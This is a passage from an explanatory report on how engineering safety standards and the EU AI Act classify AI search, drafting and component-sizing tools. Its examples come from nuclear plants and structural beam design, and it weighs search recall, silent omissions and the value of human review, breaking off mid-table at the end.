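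### The two tools under each standard

These standards cover tools for building and testing software, so applying them to beams and pump repairs is an analogy. The beam design or repair plan takes the place of the executable code. DO-330 expressly allows use in other fields, such as cars and electronic hardware, but its examples don't include structural design.

The sizing tool is T3 because its output becomes part of the design and can make the design unsafe. It is still T3 if an engineer checks every size, because the class depends on what the tool produces.

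Under ISO 26262, the tool's classification depends heavily on how its output is checked. If an engineer takes each span from the drawings and recalculates the bending moment, there is good reason to expect the engineer to catch a wrong span. That could justify TD1 and therefore TCL1. If the only check is a solver that receives its span from the same language model, a wrong span will pass, and the tool belongs at TD3 and TCL3. An engineer's approval alone wouldn't justify TD1, because professionals in the experiments described earlier often missed more than half of the planted errors.

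The search tool is harder to classify, but it is probably T1 and so needs no qualification. IEC 61508 puts a tool in T1 if its output can't contribute to the code "directly or indirectly". An engineer might well base a repair on what the search returns, but programmers also base their code on what a requirements tool shows them, and the standard gives that tool as an example of T1.

ISO 26262 leads to nearly the opposite result. A missing crack report can leave a defect undiscovered, so the impact is TI2. The search tool gives no sign that it has missed a report, so it belongs at TCL3 with the unreviewed sizing tool, unless the plant has another way to find the report.

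Under DO-330, the qualification the search tool needs depends on what work the plant stops doing. If engineers still go through the maintenance log themselves, the tool needs no qualification. If it replaces that manual search, it needs qualification at TQL-5. If a search that finds no faults also lets the plant skip a physical inspection of the bracket, the tool needs TQL-4.

| Use | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | DO-330, most critical work |
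|---|---|---|---|
| Search, with a separate manual search | T1 | TCL1 or TCL2, depending on how thorough the manual search is | No qualification |
| Search alone | T1 | TCL3 | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the plant also skips an inspection |
| Sizing, with every size recalculated from the drawings | T3 | TCL1 | No qualification |
| Sizing alone | T3 | TCL3 | TQL-1 |

DO-330 sets looser requirements for tools that can only miss errors, which is sensible because a search does harm only if there is a crack and the tool misses the report of it. If one repair in 100 involves a bracket with a recorded crack, and the tool misses 5% of those reports, it misleads the engineer in one repair in 2,000. The sizing tool in the earlier example gets one size in 500 dangerously wrong, even when nothing else has failed. But at an old plant where one bracket in ten has a crack, the same search tool would mislead the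 engineer in one repair in 200.

ISO 26262 is the most useful of the three for deciding whether to drop review, because it gives credit for other checks and covers each way the tool could fail. The analogy is still imperfect. A beam's safety margin may absorb a moderate error, whereas a single wrong instruction in a program can cause a failure. But developers can run a program thousands of times before anyone depends on it, while a builder can't easily test a beam under a once-in-50-years snow load.

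### Why generative AI is hard to qualify

To test a conventional tool for qualification, engineers run a set of cases and compare the results with the expected ones. A pass is convincing because the tool will produce the same output next time. A language model's output is usually partly random, so repeating the same request can produce a different beam size.

Developers can often turn off most of this randomness. But *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) points out that small changes in wording can still change the answer substantially. Passing a test that asks for "a 6 m beam" is therefore weak evidence that the model will correctly handle a request for "a beam spanning six metres". Repeatable output can also be wrong, since the model may misread a drawing the same way every time.

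A language model also lacks a specification that gives the right answer to every request. This is less of a problem for sizing than for search, because testers can generate thousands of simple beams and calculate the correct bending moment for each, but they can't calculate the right answers to thousands of searches.

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) similarly says that developers can more easily show that an AI model meets safety requirements when the model is based on a known scientific relationship. The report also describes how a model that keeps learning from common cases may overlook extreme but critical ones. For example, a plant's records might contain thousands of routine inspections and only one report of a crack.

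#### New versions

IEC 61508 requires developers to qualify each new version of a tool, and AI vendors release new versions often. EL-Sayed calculates that it takes about 3 million hours of failure-free use to show, with 95% confidence, that software fails less than once per million hours. That figure is for the lowest of the standard's four safety levels, and the next level requires ten times as many hours.

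If 1,000 engineers each used the sizing tool for 2,000 hours a year, they would take 18 months to accumulate 3 million hours. If the vendor replaced the model every six months, no version would reach that total. The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every failure, which is unlikely because an undersized beam can look normal until it bears a rare load.

An office can reduce this problem by staying on one version and repeating its own tests before accepting a new one. In the meantime, it goes without improvements and depends on the vendor to keep the old version available. An office can't do this with a model that learns continuously. ISO/IEC note that such learning undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers tested.

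It may be easier to keep the language model out of the part that needs qualification. In Luo and colleagues' sizing system, for example, developers could qualify the solver and the code checker in the usual way. Someone would still have to check the language model's inputs against the drawing, but four or five numbers are much easier to check than a whole design.

#### What newer standards add

A draft third edition of IEC 61508 would bring the standard closer to ISO 26262. According to EL-Sayed, the evidence a tool needs would depend on what its errors could do, how critical the safety function is, and where an error would show up. For a tool that can introduce errors into the most critical functions, the minimum evidence is level 1 of four if a check on the tool's own input and output would reveal the error. It is level 3 if only a check on later data would, and level 4 if there is no such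 check. In the beam example, comparing the tool's span with the drawing could reduce the requirement from level 4 to level 1.

The draft also changes which tools are exempt from qualification. The lowest class would cover tools whose errors have a negligible impact compared with human errors. A plant would find it hard to argue that a missed crack report fits that description, so the search tool might lose the exemption it probably has under the current edition.

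The definitions part of IEC's draft *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) adds terms for classes of AI technology. It also distinguishes direct verification of a tool's output, which relies on no other software tool, from indirect verification, which relies on another tool or takes place after the output has become part of the system. An engineer's hand calculation would be direct, and a check with a solver would be indirect. The distinction is useful because two programs may share a fault or, as with the wrong span, an incorrect input. IEC circulated the draft for a vote in February 2025, so the final wording may differ.

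The ISO/IEC technical report covers both AI used to design safety functions and AI inside them. Its suggestions include a supervising function that keeps the AI within safe limits, and several different systems doing the same job so that one can reveal another's mistakes. An office could apply both to the sizing tool, for instance by rejecting any span outside a set range and having a second model read the drawing separately. But a technical report offers guidance without setting a pass mark. An office that followed it would probably have a safer tool, but would still have to decide whether the tool was safe enough to use without review.

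### The FZI framework

The framework by Otten and colleagues at the FZI Research Center for Information Technology in Germany is specific to language models in engineering. It combines two ratings.

The first rating is autonomy. At level 0 the model only improves what the user gives it, and at level 1 it makes suggestions that a person must approve. At level 2 it works independently while a person monitors it, and at level 3 it works unsupervised and people use its output. The second rating is impact, which is low if errors have minimal or reversible consequences, medium if they can affect the system indirectly, and high if the model directly influences the design. Risk ranges from minimal to high and rises with both ratings.

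The framework classifies the sizing tool sensibly. The tool directly influences the design, so its impact is high. Otten and colleagues list creating design proposals as a typical medium-risk use, in which a person must confirm that the result is correct. Without that check, the tool would be high-risk and need extensive validation, fallback mechanisms and a structured safety argument.

Otten and colleagues place retrieval in the minimal-risk group, among uses "where errors do not have any impact on the system". A company can use such tools straight away, as long as a person checks whether the output is plausible. This is reasonable for a search of last year's meeting notes but wrong for the search that misses the crack report, because the engineer may then reuse a cracked bracket. A plausibility check won't reveal the missing report, since the five passages the tool returns are all plausible.

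One of the framework's own examples supports this objection. In it, a system decides whether a law applies to a situation, for users who know too little law to check the answer. Otten and colleagues rate its impact as high because if the system misses a law that applies, the company may break it. A search tool that misses a relevant crack report makes much the same kind of error. The legal tool has more autonomy, because it reaches a conclusion while the search tool leaves that to the engineer, but the framework rates autonomy separately, so the search tool's lower autonomy shouldn't lower its impact rating.

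Otten and colleagues may have meant only retrieval tasks whose errors are harmless. If so, the framework would work, but the plant would have to rate each kind of search separately. A search for earlier faults before a repair would have at least medium impact, because a mistake can carry over into later steps.

The framework also doesn't directly count checks that don't involve a person. Otten and colleagues treat autonomy as a measure of whether someone can step in and correct the model. A sizing tool would therefore get the same rating with or without a load test behind it, even though the test might catch far more errors than an engineer who approves sizes on a screen. They illustrate the framework with two examples and acknowledge that it still needs validation. The framework is a quick way to find uses that need a closer look, but a minimal rating is poor evidence that a search is safe.

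### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also sorts AI systems by risk, and many of its obligations apply to those it classifies as high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product requires an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which ranges from recruitment to the supply of electricity.

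Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The Act doesn't generally require anyone to review or approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, where two people must usually verify a match before anyone acts on it.

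The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

A system already on the market by the relevant date generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. That gives vendors a reason to release products early and describe later changes as minor. IEC 61508, by contrast, requires qualification for each new version, however small the change.

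#### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk category if it meets one of four conditions. The European Commission explains how it interprets these conditions in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Condition | A use that could qualify | A use that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as more or less useful to a decision |
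| Improving finished human work | Flagging errors in a completed document | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed decisions with earlier ones for quality control | Proposing a new outcome |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a decision | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

A system that meets a condition must also not materially influence the outcome of the decision or profile people, for example by predicting someone's reliability from personal data. If it is part of a larger system, the provider has to consider what the whole system does. This could matter for AI agents, where a harmless-looking search may feed directly into a decision.

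Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document that judgement before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, although Regulation 2026/1744 reduced the information they must provide.

The European Commission also states that a provider can't escape the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement. A person's role counts only as evidence of what the system does. For example, an official's signature on a benefit refusal doesn't change the fact that the tool recommended it.

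The draft guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But in July the compliance-software company Secure Privacy (2026) described the draft as the reference text for classification decisions made before the rules start to apply in December 2027.

#### Where the two tools fall

The Act's explanatory text lists searching as a preparatory task, so a plain search tool has a good case for exemption if it needs one. Its case as a narrow procedural task is weaker, because ranking passages by relevance in effect labels some as more useful than others. A later version that read the records and recommended reusing the bracket would no longer be exempt as a preparatory task.

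The plant's search tool probably wouldn't need the exemption. For electricity supply, the Annex III list covers only safety components, and the European Commission excludes systems that only provide information. It also excludes systems inside nuclear power plants, except those in the electrical transmission equipment, because separate nuclear law applies. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald likewise considers the Article 6(3) exemptions to be of limited relevance to critical infrastructure.

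At a gas-fired power station, whether an AI tool counts as high-risk could depend on how the vendor describes it. A tool for searching records only provides information. But the draft guidelines list detecting worn parts that need replacement as a safety function, and a vendor might advertise nearly the same software for finding equipment that needs repair. A vague description wouldn't necessarily protect the vendor, because the European Commission treats a system marketed for general use as including any high-risk uses that are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't exclude those uses if the rest of the marketing promotes them.

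The sizing tool appears to fall outside the high-risk category. Designing beams isn't on the Annex III list, and construction products aren't among the products that count for the other route. Lifts are, and the European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of AI that controls how a lift's doors close, which could be high-risk because a malfunction might injure someone. But AI that sized the cable holding up the lift could apparently avoid the high-risk rules, because the draft describes a safety component as part of the product, and design software isn't part of the lift. Neither the Act nor the draft discusses such a case directly.

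### The legal and engineering tests compared

The engineering standards classify a tool by how its errors could reach the product, while the AI Act starts from the purpose for which the provider sells the tool. The sizing tool falls into the strictest class of all three engineering standards when used alone, yet it apparently has no high-risk obligations under the Act.

The AI Act has understandable reasons for leaving a structural sizing tool off its high-risk list. Much of the list protects people from unfair decisions, such as the refusal of a job or a benefit, that no later calculation can show to be wrong. Other rules, including building codes, engineers' professional duties and product liability, already cover structures. A vendor could truthfully advertise its sizing tool as "not high-risk under the AI Act", but an engineering office would learn almost nothing from that about whether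 to check the sizes.

In aviation, developers who verify a tool's output don't have to qualify the tool, but under the AI Act, human review doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category. The Act's approach makes sense because reviewers often miss errors, and a vendor could otherwise avoid the rules by adding an "approve" button. The disadvantage is that a firm with an excellent, well-tested review process gets no more credit in the classification than one whose reviewer approves everything.

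The legal and engineering tests treat backup systems similarly. When the European Commission decides whether AI is a safety component of critical infrastructure, it considers whether something else would prevent the harm. For example, it doesn't class a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance as high-risk, because the pipeline's existing safety systems work independently of the tool. ISO 26262 would support a similar conclusion, but only after the developers had shown that those systems would catch the tool's errors. A pressure valve may prevent an explosion after the tool overlooks a blockage, but it won't reveal a crack that the tool has missed.

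## Searching and drafting safety documents

Under IEC 61508, a plant could probably use its search tool without qualifying it, while ISO 26262 would put the same tool in its strictest class. Which approach is more sensible depends on what the engineer wants from the search.

The argument for leaving search unreviewed is strong in the simplest case, where the tool only finds documents. An engineer who needs the torque for the bolts on a pump bracket opens the procedure and reads the figure there. If the tool returns the procedure for a different pump, the engineer can usually tell from the title. A second engineer checking the search results would mostly repeat what the first was about to do.

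Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told The Markup that if the AI fails to find something, the worker can "just fall back to the previous way they would search". That works for the bolt torque, because the engineer knows that a procedure exists, but an engineer who has never heard of the crack report has no reason to look for it again.

### Neutron Enterprise at Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon's databases hold about 2 billion pages, and staff need to know the plant well to search them, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. In one case, a problem with a single valve took 181 working days to investigate. An investigation involves much more than searching, so a better search tool would have saved only part of that time.

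Neutron's retrieval models turn each passage and question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A search for a cracked bracket can therefore find a report of a "linear indication" in a pump support, which is how an inspector might describe a crack.

PG&E, which runs the plant, said Neutron would cut search times from hours to seconds, according to World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024). Staff reportedly spend 15,000 hours a year searching, equivalent to seven or eight full-time jobs, so the possible saving is substantial. But PG&E made its claim before it had results, and told Utility Dive that it wouldn't have hard data on time savings until staff had used the tool for some time. Maureen Zawalick, the executive who made the 15,000-hour estimate, later told Oak Ridge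 that productivity had risen in certain areas, but gave no figure.

PG&E ran the first version on computers at the plant with no cloud connection, and its first users searched only public regulatory documents. PG&E expected more staff to be using it to search and summarise the plant's own records by the third quarter of 2025. Jordan Tyman, who oversees the project, has since described a search tool built on Diablo Canyon's own documents, and Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) described the work there as ongoing in August. The savings may not last long. US regulators renewed the plant's licences in April 2026, but California law still requires its two reactors to close in 2029 and 2030, as the American Nuclear Society (2026) noted in a letter urging the state to keep them running.

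In August 2026, after a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon launched a version for the whole US industry, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). One part uses regulations and industry guidance to answer plain-language questions, and another finds reports of past operating problems and lets the user chat about them, World Nuclear News reported. By October, most of the 94 US reactors had adopted some kind of AI tool, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

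### Four uses that look alike

An engineer repairing the pump could type any of these requests into the same box.

| Use | Example | What the engineer can check | Error likely to go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a passage | "Where is the torque for the bracket bolts?" | The original text | An out-of-date version |
| Summarising it | "What did the last inspection find?" | The summary against the full report | A changed number or a missing qualification |
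| Answering from several records | "Can we reuse this bracket?" | The passages the answer cites | A record that contradicts the answer |
| Concluding that nothing exists | "Does any inspection requirement apply?" | Nothing, without searching again | Any requirement the tool missed |

The chance of noticing an error falls from the top of the table to the bottom. An engineer has to read a passage to use it, so checking it takes no extra work. A summary saves time only if the engineer doesn't read the whole report, but reading the report is how they would notice a plausible error in the summary. The Markup notes that Neutron's summaries could be wrong but wouldn't change the documents. That protects only the workers who go on to read the documents.

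Citations make answers easier to check. NIVA provides them, and researchers at Texas A&M University have built a nuclear research tool that gives the name and page number of each source. One of the researchers warned that general AI models tend to invent technical details such as safety margins when pressed, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026). With a page number, an engineer can catch an invented margin in a minute or two.

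Citations don't show whether an answer left out a relevant record. Suppose an engineer asks a search tool whether a bracket can be reused, and the tool answers yes, citing a 2015 inspection that found it sound. The citation is accurate, but the engineer may still not learn that another inspector found a crack in 2021.

When the tool reports that no inspection requirement applies, the engineer has no passage to check, so a correct answer looks the same as a failed search. The engineer may still act directly on this answer, for example by skipping the inspection.

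### Precision, recall and silent omission

A search tool's precision is the share of the documents it returns that are relevant, and its recall is the share of all relevant documents that it returns. If 40 documents are relevant to a repair and the tool returns 50 documents, including 38 of those 40, its precision is 76% and its recall is 95%.

The engineer can measure precision by reading the results and counting the useless ones. To measure recall, the engineer would need to know that there were 40 records to find. The results don't contain that number, so the engineer can't tell from them that two records are missing.

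A recall of 95% is often too low for a search that has to be complete. If the tool finds each of 40 records independently with probability 0.95, the chance that it finds them all is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and the chance that it misses at least one is about 87%. To reduce the chance of missing any to 5%, the tool would have to find each record with a probability of nearly 99.9%.

In practice, misses tend to come in groups. If the software can't read one inspector's handwriting, it may miss all of that inspector's reports. With the same average recall, more searches will then be complete, but the incomplete ones will miss more documents.

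The recall an engineer needs depends on the question. The tool will almost certainly find an answer if any one of the 40 records would provide it, but when only one relevant record exists, such as the crack report, the tool misses it 5% of the time.

A search that finds no inspection requirement is evidence that none applies. Suppose a requirement applies to one repair in ten, and the tool finds it 95% of the time when it applies. In 1,000 repairs, the tool will correctly report no requirement about 900 times and miss one about 5 times. A report of no requirement is therefore wrong about 0.6% of the time, which might be acceptable for a drainage pump but not for a reactor coolant pump. If the requirement applied to half of all repairs, such a report would be wrong nearly 5% of the time.

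#### Measuring recall

A plant can estimate recall without knowing how many relevant records exist. It has an engineer search by hand, then counts how many of the records the engineer found were also returned by the tool. If the engineer finds 30 records and the tool returned 27 of them, the tool's estimated recall is 90%. The true figure is probably lower, because records that are hard for the tool to find are often hard for people to find too.

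Atomic Canyon says its models deliver results 40% more accurate than existing products, Utility Dive reported. A plant can't work out the models' recall from that figure. An increase in recall from 50% to 70% would be a 40% improvement, and the better tool would still miss three in ten relevant records. Atomic Canyon later planned a public benchmark with Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, and promised to release the data and scoring software, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*. The benchmark would be most useful to plants if it scored recall separately from the quality of the written answers.

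Recall also depends on settings that many users never see. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Idaho researchers varied five of them in a Microsoft tool that retrieves passages and writes documents from them. With a loose cut-off for relevance, the tool added general statements about nuclear plants that had no clear basis in the project's documents. With the strictest cut-off, it kept close to its sources but left out some details, including the wind and snow loads. When neighbouring passages didn't overlap, the text covered the reactor building well but didn't reliably cover the cooling systems.

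The researchers judged the results by reading them, and they report repeated runs for only one of the five settings. Because the tool's output varies from run to run, the test is weak evidence about which settings are best. It is better evidence that a stricter filter can make the contents of a text more trustworthy but less complete.

### From search to drafting

A drafting tool passes the retrieved text to a language model, which writes a document from it. Richard Klafter, Atomic Canyon's head of engineering, told Oak Ridge that retrieving the wrong content causes language models to hallucinate. Missing content may be harder to notice, because the model can write a fluent page without it.

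#### Everstar's Gordian

The US Department of Energy and Everstar have tested Everstar's drafting tool, Gordian. It wrote a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day. The department said a team would typically need four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). Gordian cites its sources, and experts wrote the instructions it follows at each step, including when it checks its own work.

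An expert reviewer called the chapter "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that others will revise. That is a good verdict for a draft, but it comes from one reviewer, and the department that quoted it took part in the project.

The department also said that Gordian needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges. For example, a pump's bearings might normally run at 60 to 80°C and have a safety limit of 110°C. If a draft gives 110°C as the top of the normal range, operators might run the bearings up to the limit. A reviewer who checked only that each number had a citation would miss the error, because 110°C would appear in the source documents.

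Comparing one day with four to six weeks also leaves out the time needed for checking. At 20 minutes a page, one reviewer would need about 69 hours to check 208 pages, which is nearly two working weeks. Gordian would still save a lot of work, but less than the comparison suggests.

#### The Idaho case study

Sinha Roy and colleagues describe a similar test in more detail. They used Microsoft's tool to write the first chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a facility that will host experimental reactors. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, because the government's secure cloud didn't yet offer newer ones. The researchers also gave ChatGPT and Claude the same prompt for one section and scored all three versions out of five.

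| | Microsoft's tool | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Units and technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Citations | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Microsoft's tool gave the containment building's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second. ChatGPT and Claude both gave the correct figure, 5,500. ChatGPT got full marks for factual correctness but left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. A reviewer could have confirmed every fact in that section without noticing that a major safety system was missing.

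Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the whole chapter from Microsoft's tool. They found equipment, such as boric acid control and emergency core cooling, that belongs to other types of reactor. One reviewer objected that the chapter gave a power of 600 megawatts for a facility designed for reactors of up to 20 megawatts. The tool couldn't read tables or images, so the chapter lacked parameters that appeared only in them. The chapter also contained leftover instructions and fragments of conversation between AI agents.

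The analysts still considered the chapter an acceptable first draft and estimated, without timing the work, that starting from it would save about half the usual time. The chapter's mistakes are a poor guide to newer tools, since the government cloud was due to retire GPT-4o about a month after the study. Claude's perfect score suggests that better models make fewer such errors, but it covers only one section.

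The laboratory had planned a stricter test. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, proposed comparing the AI's document with an approved one written by people, using reviewers who hadn't worked on the original. Energy Department staff would then have reviewed a final version as if it were a real submission. The case study used a new document template, which ruled out a section-by-section comparison with the approved version, and relied on the analysts' comments instead. Because those comments list only the errors the analysts noticed, they don't show how many the analysts missed, which a plant would need to know before relying on expert review to catch a drafting tool's mistakes.

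### The dispute over faster licensing

The Energy Department wants AI to write first drafts so that experts can spend their time refining and reviewing them. Both Idaho reports describe safety documents as an obstacle to building new reactors. The 2025 plan gives the example of the reactor developer NuScale, whose application involved about two million pages and took US regulators more than 250,000 staff hours to review.

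Developers also point to a shortage of engineers. Lauderdale told Axios that the industry couldn't achieve its goals without generative AI to expand what its workforce can do. Microsoft has committed $60 million to a partnership with the department, and one of the partnership's aims is to cut licensing paperwork, according to Larson (2026), in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*.

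The NuScale figure, however, measures the regulator's review, not the developer's drafting. It equals about 125 people working for a year. Faster drafting wouldn't reduce that work by itself, and could add to it if it led developers to submit longer or more frequent applications.

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf raise a more basic objection in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. They argue that writing a safety analysis is part of how engineers find hazards. For example, an engineer who has to explain what each valve does when the power fails may discover that two backup systems depend on the same battery. Someone who only reviews a fluent AI-written paragraph about the valves might not think to check for this.

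An Energy Department spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian could itself uncover problems by identifying missing or inconsistent information that might otherwise get through several rounds of human review. Both arguments could be right. Software can compare thousands of pages for conflicting numbers much faster than people can. But if nobody has noticed that a plant's backup systems share a battery, no document describes the hazard, and a tool that summarises documents may not identify it.

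The two tests don't settle the dispute, because engineers had already done much of the analysis. Experts wrote Gordian's source documents, and Idaho's sources included existing reports on hazards and how components could fail. Guerra and Khlaaf's objection is much weaker when AI writes up conclusions that engineers have already reached.

It is stronger for the department's longer-term plans, which include using AI to generate entire preliminary safety analyses. These documents contain the hazard and accident analyses. Experts who reviewed them instead of writing them would not have worked through the design, and reviewers often miss errors in finished work. It would be safer for engineers to identify the hazards first, then use AI to write the descriptions and look for contradictions.

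### Expansion beyond search

A plant that has paid for a search tool has a reason to find more uses for it. Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society told The Markup that AI could make document retrieval more efficient, but that she didn't trust a nuclear plant to use it only for that.

The industry now plans much of the wider use she predicted. Tyman told Oak Ridge that the next step at Diablo Canyon was to use the tool to develop procedures, training and assessments. In its online listing for *Neutron*, Atomic Canyon now advertises uses "from emergency response to design changes".

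NIVA's developers planned early on to go beyond search. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation to US regulators, listed troubleshooting among its three initial uses, with AI helping to plan the response to degraded equipment. Atomic Canyon intended to begin a pilot of this assistant by the end of 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it will suggest possible equipment failures and cite records that engineers can check before they act. Engineers can use these records to confirm that a suggested cause is plausible, but not that the tool has considered a more likely one.

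Wider use is not by itself evidence of harm. Atomic Canyon has been open about these plans and intends to run a restricted trial before a general release. According to the IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Slashdot, the industry's current assistants work under human supervision and are kept well away from plant operations. Better troubleshooting could also prevent accidents.

The greater danger is that people will rely on an old approval for a new use. Diablo Canyon's state-appointed safety committee examined Neutron in December 2024 and January 2025 and had no safety concerns. The first version of Neutron searched only public regulatory documents, so the committee's conclusion is little evidence that a tool that suggests why a pump has failed would be safe.

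Staff can also expand their use of the tool without any new software. An engineer who has used it to find the right procedure many times may type "does any inspection requirement apply?" into the same search box and trust the answer. No manager has approved that use, and probably none will notice it. To reduce the risk, the plant could have the software respond to such questions with a list of the records it searched and a warning that it may have missed something. Managers could also read a sample of queries to see how staff use the tool.

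### When search can go unreviewed

A plant can reasonably leave a search unreviewed when the engineer will recognise the document they need and read its current version before acting. The engineer will then notice a failed search, as long as they can still search the old way. Summaries can go unreviewed when they only help an engineer decide which reports to read first. Someone should read the source before a number from a summary goes into a repair plan.

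If the work depends on finding every relevant record, and a missed one could lead to an injury, the plant needs another check. Suppose the tool misses 5% of relevant records and a manual search of the maintenance log misses 20%. Together they miss 1% if they fail for unrelated reasons. A second query to the same tool would help much less, because neither query can find a page that the software could not read.

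Staff could use some of the time saved to do these checks. If Neutron cut the 15,000 hours of searching by 90%, a tenth of the time saved would be enough for 450 manual searches a year, at three hours each. For the pump, an engineer could also inspect the bracket itself, which might reveal a crack that nobody had reported.

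## Sizing components automatically

If an engineer finds a crack in the pump bracket, the plant needs a stronger bracket, which the sizing tool can design. The sizing calculation is easier to automate without human review than the search for cracks, because software can check a size more easily than it can check a search. But the calculation is only one part of the sizing job.

### The steps of sizing

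| Step | In the beam example | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the loads and conditions | A 6-metre span carrying 20 kilonewtons per metre | The tool assumes an office, but the room will hold archives |
| Choose a model and the code rules | A beam resting on a support at each end, with limits on stress and sag | The tool leaves out the limit on sag |
| Calculate | The bending moment and the strength needed to resist it | A mistake in the arithmetic |
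| Select a size | The smallest standard beam that meets the limits | The tool reads the wrong row of a table |
| Confirm that it fits | Sound supports and enough room for the beam | A duct already runs through the space |

Repeating the work with other software can reveal errors in the third and fourth steps, but not in the first two, because the second program starts from the same load and rules. The last step depends on the building itself.

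The greatest bending moment in this beam, calculated earlier, is 90 kilonewton-metres. Suppose the steel can take a stress of 235 megapascals, and leave out the safety factors that a real design code would add. Dividing the moment by the stress gives the section modulus the beam needs, a measure of how well the shape of its cross-section resists bending:

90 kNm ÷ 235 MPa = 383 cm³.

The IPE 270, a standard European beam 27 centimetres deep, has a section modulus of 429 cm³. Under this load its stress would be 210 megapascals, so it is strong enough. But it would sag by about 28 millimetres, and the code checker in Luo and colleagues' system allows only 24 for this span. A tool that left out the sag rule would calculate every number correctly and still choose this beam.

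Suppose the true load is 30 kilonewtons per metre, because the client plans to fill the room with archive shelves. The moment also rises by half, to 135 kilonewton-metres, and the beam needs a section modulus of 574 cm³. The stress in the IPE 270 would be 315 megapascals, about a third more than the steel can take. A second program that takes its load from the tool will pass the beam, as with the wrong span earlier.

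An engineer who works out the load separately can catch the error with one multiplication, without calculating a stress. If the beams are 4 metres apart, and the floor and its contents weigh 7.5 kilonewtons per square metre, each metre of beam carries 30 kilonewtons, not the tool's figure of 20. But the engineer needs to know about the archive, which the client may have mentioned only in an email and not on the drawings. A wrong load can therefore be harder to catch than a wrong span.

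### Three kinds of sizing tool

A validated calculator applies fixed formulas, and people have compared its results with known answers. Luo and colleagues tested their solver on ten standard structures. For simple beams, its figures for sag, bending moment and stress were within 1% of the textbook solutions. For trusses, frames and beams with several supports, its results were within 2–3% of separate models in ANSYS, a commercial engineering program. These are good results for the third step, but they don't show whether the load was right.

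A learned predictor is a machine-learning model trained on past designs that estimates a component's size without working through the formulas. It can compare thousands of options quickly. However, if it was trained on spans of 3 to 10 metres, it might return a plausible but wrong size for a 14-metre span. For a simple beam, a validated calculator can check the answer with almost no extra effort, so there is little reason to rely on the predictor alone.

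A language model can attempt all the steps. It can take a load from an email, choose the rules, write the calculation and recommend a beam. It is therefore the most flexible of the three, but it can also go wrong in the most ways.

#### Tests on structures and wiring

*Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested the modelling and calculation steps. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 written descriptions of 20 frames (structures of connected beams and columns) and asked it to write a complete analysis program for each frame in three engineering packages. They repeated every task ten times.

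An average of 18% of the programs for OpenSees were correct, while none of those for the other two packages, SAP2000 and ETABS, were correct. Even in OpenSees, GPT-5.2 failed most of the problems on all ten attempts, so trying again would rarely have helped. One faulty program left out points that the software needed to assemble the structure.

Models newer than GPT-5.2 may do much better. Some failures would also be harmless, because a program that doesn't run can't produce an undersized beam. In Luo and colleagues' system, by contrast, a language model supplied the inputs to a fixed solver, and 98.6% of the final designs met the codes. The two studies used different problems and measures, so the solver may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is still a good reason not to have a language model write a new calculation when a tested one already exists.

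A case from electrical design shows errors in the other steps. *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* (Gass and Lucietto, 2026), a paper for the American Society for Engineering Education, describes using an AI tool to choose wires and circuit breakers for two heat pumps in a house. The wire must be thick enough not to overheat, and the breaker must cut off the current before it does damage. The designer gave the tool the manufacturer's limits. For the larger heat pump, the wiring had to carry at least 22 amps and the breaker could be rated at no more than 30 amps.

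| | AI's first answer | AI's answer after questions | Designer's final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker, smaller unit | 20 A | 25 A | 25 A |
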